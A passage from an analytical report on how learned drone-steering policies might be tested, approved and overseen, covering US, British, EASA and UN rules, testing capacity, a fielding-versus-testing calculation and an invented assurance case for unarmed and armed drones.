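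Congress may also write some of the rules into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a Senate committee's draft that would codify the existing review process and testing criteria and create a record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. That record would be particularly useful for drones, because armed forces publish little about their failures. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon, and when Liang wrote, it was unclear whether the Senate text would become law.

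### British rules, European aviation and the UN

Britain's standard is "appropriate human oversight", set out in Joint Service Publication 936 of November 2024, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. Wider British doctrine calls for "meaningful human control" through human involvement suited to the context. In practice, this leaves about as much room for interpretation as the American wording. The two countries' rules differ more in scope, because the British publication covers AI throughout defence. It therefore applies to a learned policy on an unarmed drone, which the American weapons directive does not cover.

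The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) regulates civil aviation, but its guidance on machine learning is useful to a military because it explains how to produce evidence. Engineers can normally trace aviation software back to written requirements, piece by piece. They cannot do this with the thousands of weights in a neural network. In a concept paper published in 2024, EASA therefore asks for "learning assurance", which is evidence about the whole process that produced the network. In simplified form, the developers have to:

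1. Define the conditions in which the network will operate.
2. Show that the training and test data cover those conditions, and keep the two sets of data separate.
3. Train the network and measure its performance, including whether small changes in input cause large changes in output.
4. Install it on the aircraft's computer and test it again, since rounding or compression may have altered its behaviour.
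5. Check independently that the data and tests were adequate.

In reinforcement learning, most of the data come from a simulator, so the second step means comparing the simulator with the intended conditions. A careful comparison might have shown, for example, that the Dutch interceptor's simulator produced no false detections.

EASA's 2024 paper offers only part of a method for approving a fast-reaction policy. It focuses on supervised and unsupervised learning, in which a network learns from a fixed dataset, and on systems that assist people or work with them. It leaves reinforcement learning and more independent automation to later guidance.

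Government experts at the UN have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for about a decade. They had a draft text but no treaty when Just Security reviewed the talks in July 2026, partly because states disagree about how to define these weapons. A growing number of states want regulation or a ban, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The dispute is about weapons that select and attack targets, so a treaty would probably include little about an AI policy that only steers a drone.

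### Who would do the testing

Good rules do not help much without people who can apply them. In *Risk Assessment of Reinforcement Learning AI Systems*, written for RAND, Bunch, Hou and colleagues (2024) assessed whether the Pentagon could use reinforcement learning to help senior commanders run large operations. They found that the department lacks specialists and struggles to keep them because industry pays well. Larger tasks also need more training data, and may need more than the department can supply. The researchers searched the literature but found no way to solve all the problems of a broad application together.

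Bunch and colleagues recommend starting with narrow uses. This favours fast-reaction policies, since a network that steers for a few seconds is among the narrowest military applications. Such a policy avoids much of the data problem but still needs scarce specialists to train and test it. They also advise the department to establish what reinforcement learning adds to existing technology. For a drone, that means comparing the policy with both a fixed route and a good planner that can replan during the flight.

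*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, uses autonomous drones to examine eight bottlenecks in the military's adoption of AI. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, interviewed experts from the Pentagon, the Ukrainian forces, industry and universities. The barriers he describes include entrenched habits, slow procedures and a weakened industrial base. He expects a total war against an equally strong opponent to reduce most of them, but not all, because solving technical problems and building factories take time even in an emergency.

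Steckler would keep some barriers. He argues that the Pentagon should modernise testing and oversight, and invest more in test environments and in teams that attack the systems to find weaknesses. Cutting back testing and oversight could endanger soldiers and also slow adoption, since crews won't use a system they don't trust.

The Pentagon has cut back one of its main sources of independent evidence. Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in the 1980s to check weapons independently of the people who buy them. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, roughly half its previous staff. Liang reports that the budget request in 2026 then proposed cutting its funding by two-thirds.

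The military services conduct many tests themselves, so these cuts need not reduce the number of flights by the same proportion, but they leave fewer independent people to question whether the flights were realistic. The directive makes this office responsible for overseeing test standards, including those for systems that change after their first operational tests, and the Senate draft would write its testing role into law. The White House memorandum also orders standard test methods and plans for an AI test range, but the range depends on funding from Congress.

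### Fielding quickly or testing first

The pressure for speed is strong. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the June memorandum as a shift towards prioritising rapid adoption. In October, a spokesperson for the American counter-drone task force said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). A Pentagon memo of 30 November calls for a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

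The best argument for fielding a policy early is that an enemy keeps learning during testing. CSIS argues that Russia learns from every engagement and that the United States cannot match this by deliberating. A test range also cannot reproduce everything that happens at the front, and a tested policy may be out of date by the time crews receive it.

Russia's example is weaker evidence than it first appears, because CSIS refers to fully autonomous Russian systems in use in Ukraine but also says that nobody has yet fielded a drone that is truly autonomous from start to finish. A military also doesn't automatically learn from using a system, because it often cannot recover the drone or its flight data.

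An invented example shows what the choice depends on. A unit flies 100 missions a month and loses 10 drones with its present software. There is a 70 per cent chance that a new policy is good and will reduce this to 4, and a 30 per cent chance that it is bad and will raise it to 20. Three months of testing would reveal which it is. If the unit uses the policy immediately, it will find out after one month and return to the old software if necessary. The expected losses over a year are:

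use at once: (0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 20) + 11 × (0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 10) = 72.6

test first: 3 × 10 + 9 × (0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 10) = 82.2

Using the policy at once saves about 10 drones compared with testing it first. If an enemy can exploit a bad policy, so that the unit loses 60 drones in the first month instead of 20, the expected loss from immediate use rises to 84.6 drones and testing first becomes slightly better. The two choices are equal at 52 first-month losses. The unit also has to recognise a bad policy within a month, which it may fail to do if it cannot tell why drones are disappearing.

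The calculation covers only drone losses, and nobody should treat a mistake that could kill civilians or friendly troops as equivalent to losing a few aircraft. Early use is therefore easier to defend for cheap, unarmed drones than for weapons, provided the unit keeps good records.

There is also less disagreement about evaluation than the slogans suggest. CSIS wants early experiments in training and exercises, with analysis of where the software fails, and the White House memorandum calls for rigorous testing. The main dispute is over how much evidence a system needs before it leaves the test range, and whether it is acceptable to gather the rest in combat.

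### An assurance case for an unarmed drone

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in stated conditions. Gaps are easier to find in an assurance case than in a file of test results, because each part of the claim needs its own support.

This example uses an invented drone with invented limits. It has fixed wings, flies at 40 metres per second and photographs roads behind the front. It carries no weapon and does not mark targets for anyone else. If its receiver picks up a radar that is not on the map, a learned policy steers the drone for up to 20 seconds, or 800 metres. During that time, an onboard planner works out a new route, which the autopilot then follows.

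The claim is that version 7 of the policy may reroute the drone without asking an operator on missions within the permitted conditions, and that it will lose the drone in fewer than 1 in 10 reroutes, do better than staying on the planned route, and keep the drone inside its assigned airspace.

A loss rate of one in 10 would be unacceptable for an airliner, but a commander might accept it for drones if the unit would lose three in 10 by flying on past the radar. On the test range, a drone counts as lost if it crashes or if a radar tracks it continuously for more than 10 seconds. The team has to settle this definition before the first flight.

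**The permitted conditions.** All of these must hold:

- The receiver identifies one of three radar types used in testing.
- The wind is below 12 metres per second.
- The positions from satellite navigation and from the camera agree to within 50 metres.
- The battery can cover the longest permitted detour and the flight home.
- The assigned airspace contains no crewed aircraft and lies over thinly populated ground.

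**The evidence.** Different parts of the claim need different kinds:

| Part of the claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| The receiver notices the radar | Flights past real transmitters of all three types, and 30 hours without a radar or a false alarm |
| Each command respects the aircraft's limits | A proof covering every permitted input, with a check in flight that inputs stay in that range |
| The drone stays in its airspace | Tests of the runtime safeguard close to the boundary, in strong wind and with position errors |
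| Rerouting beats the alternatives | The same 1,000 simulated missions flown with the policy, the fixed plan and a fast planner |
| Losses stay below 1 in 10 | At least 29 real reroutes without a loss for each radar type |
| An opponent cannot easily exploit the policy | A separate team that trains an adversary and moves real radars during flights |
| Crews know when to withdraw permission | Exercises with rare, unannounced failures |

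The 30 quiet hours would support a limit of one false alarm in 10 hours, again with 95 per cent confidence. The 29 reroutes are enough only if the trials are independent. If the team saves money by testing 10 reroutes in each flight, and their results have a correlation of 0.1, it needs about 55 reroutes for each radar type.

The simulated comparison is probably the weakest evidence, because it depends on guesses about enemy radars and how their crews use them. The proof cannot make up for this, because it can show that a turn is within the aircraft's limits but not that the turn leads away from danger. If the fast planner does as well as the policy in the comparison, the military should use the planner and avoid most of the work of building a case for trust.

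If a permitted condition no longer holds or the safeguard overrides the policy, the autopilot falls back to the nearest of several escape routes in the mission plan. If the drone's position estimate is unreliable, it flies a fixed compass heading towards friendly territory for two minutes (about 4.8 kilometres) and then tries to land. It erases the policy before landing so that an enemy cannot train against it. The team has to test the escape routes and the compass flight separately.

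**Withdrawing permission.** The drone can suspend its own permission during a flight, for example after two safeguard overrides in a minute. The commander suspends it for every drone if one leaves its airspace without explanation, if the enemy captures a drone with its software intact, or if an unfamiliar radar type appears. Permission ends when the unit moves to a new theatre. It also ends after 90 days unless somebody renews it.

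Losses also need a rule. For example, the commander could examine reroutes in blocks of 20 and suspend permission after five losses in a block. A policy that loses 1 drone in 10 would trigger a suspension in about 4 per cent of blocks, and one with three times that loss rate would do so in about 76 per cent, so the rule usually detects a serious decline quickly. Unexplained losses after a reroute must count against the policy, because leaving them out would make its record look better than it is.

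**Retesting after an update.** The team should decide in advance which evidence each change invalidates:

| Change | Minimum retesting |
|---|---|
| New map or airspace boundary | Check the data, then rerun affected simulations and boundary tests |
| New receiver software | Repeat the detection flights and quiet hours, plus some complete reroutes |
| New policy weights | Repeat the proofs, simulations, adversary training and real reroutes |
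| New battery, wing or camera | Repeat the flight tests and check the safeguard's margins |
| New radar type or theatre | Revise the permitted conditions and collect new evidence for them |
| New mode, or new switch between modes | Test the mode and every route into and out of it |

The last row is based on the directive's instruction to testers to identify new operating states. A state transition matrix lists the modes a system can be in and the switches it can make between them. If engineers let the drone go straight from rerouting to landing, they add a new switch, even if both modes already existed. The drone might then land while the policy is still turning it. Under the directive, changes to this matrix may require new operational tests of the whole system.

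Repeating every real reroute after each retraining is expensive. The team could reduce the cost by showing that the old and new versions behave almost identically across the permitted conditions, then flying a smaller sample from the cases where they differ most. It should decide how much difference is acceptable before comparing them, because a team under pressure to release an update will be tempted to call any difference small.

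### If the policy could affect a weapon

Suppose the same policy steers an armed drone towards a column of tanks that an operator has selected. The policy still doesn't choose the target, so the drone may remain semi-autonomous under the directive. But a detour can change the attack. If it adds six minutes, tanks moving at 30 kilometres an hour could be 3 kilometres from where the drone was due to reach them.

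Just Security discusses a similar case, in which a swarm sets out to attack a formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the operator's original choice still covers each tank or the drones are now selecting new targets.

These parts of the assurance case would need stronger evidence:

| Claim | Failure on the unarmed drone | Failure on the armed drone |
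|---|---|---|
| The position is accurate | Photographs of the wrong road | An attack on the wrong place |
| The radar is real | An unnecessary detour | A weapon sent after a decoy, if it targets radars |
| The detour is acceptable | Late photographs | An attack after the situation has changed |
| The fallback is safe | A lost drone | An armed drone on the ground or over a town |
| An opponent cannot exploit the policy | The enemy shoots down more drones | The enemy draws an attack onto people it chooses |

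A little arithmetic shows how much stronger. Suppose 2 per cent of missions involve something outside the permitted conditions, the drone fails to notice a fifth of these cases, and the policy then reacts badly in half of them:

0.02 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.002

This is two bad reactions in 1,000 missions. With the reconnaissance drone, the unit might lose two aircraft. If each bad reaction could lead to an unintended attack, a commander might want fewer than one in 100,000 missions. Showing that rate by testing alone would take about 300,000 missions without such a failure, and those missions would have to include the conditions nobody expected.

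Designers can avoid relying on the policy for this claim by keeping the policy disconnected from the weapon. After any reroute, a simple lock would keep the weapon disabled until an operator had checked a current picture and reconfirmed the target. Engineers could verify the lock with conventional methods, and most of the evidence about steering would remain useful. The operator would still need an accurate position and enough time to judge the picture.

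An enemy could exploit this protection by switching on a radar to make the drone reroute, then jamming the link so that no operator could confirm the target. The drone would have to return without attacking. A commander who wants it to attack anyway would have to let the software decide whether the operator's earlier choice still applies, and would need far stronger evidence than the reconnaissance drone can provide.
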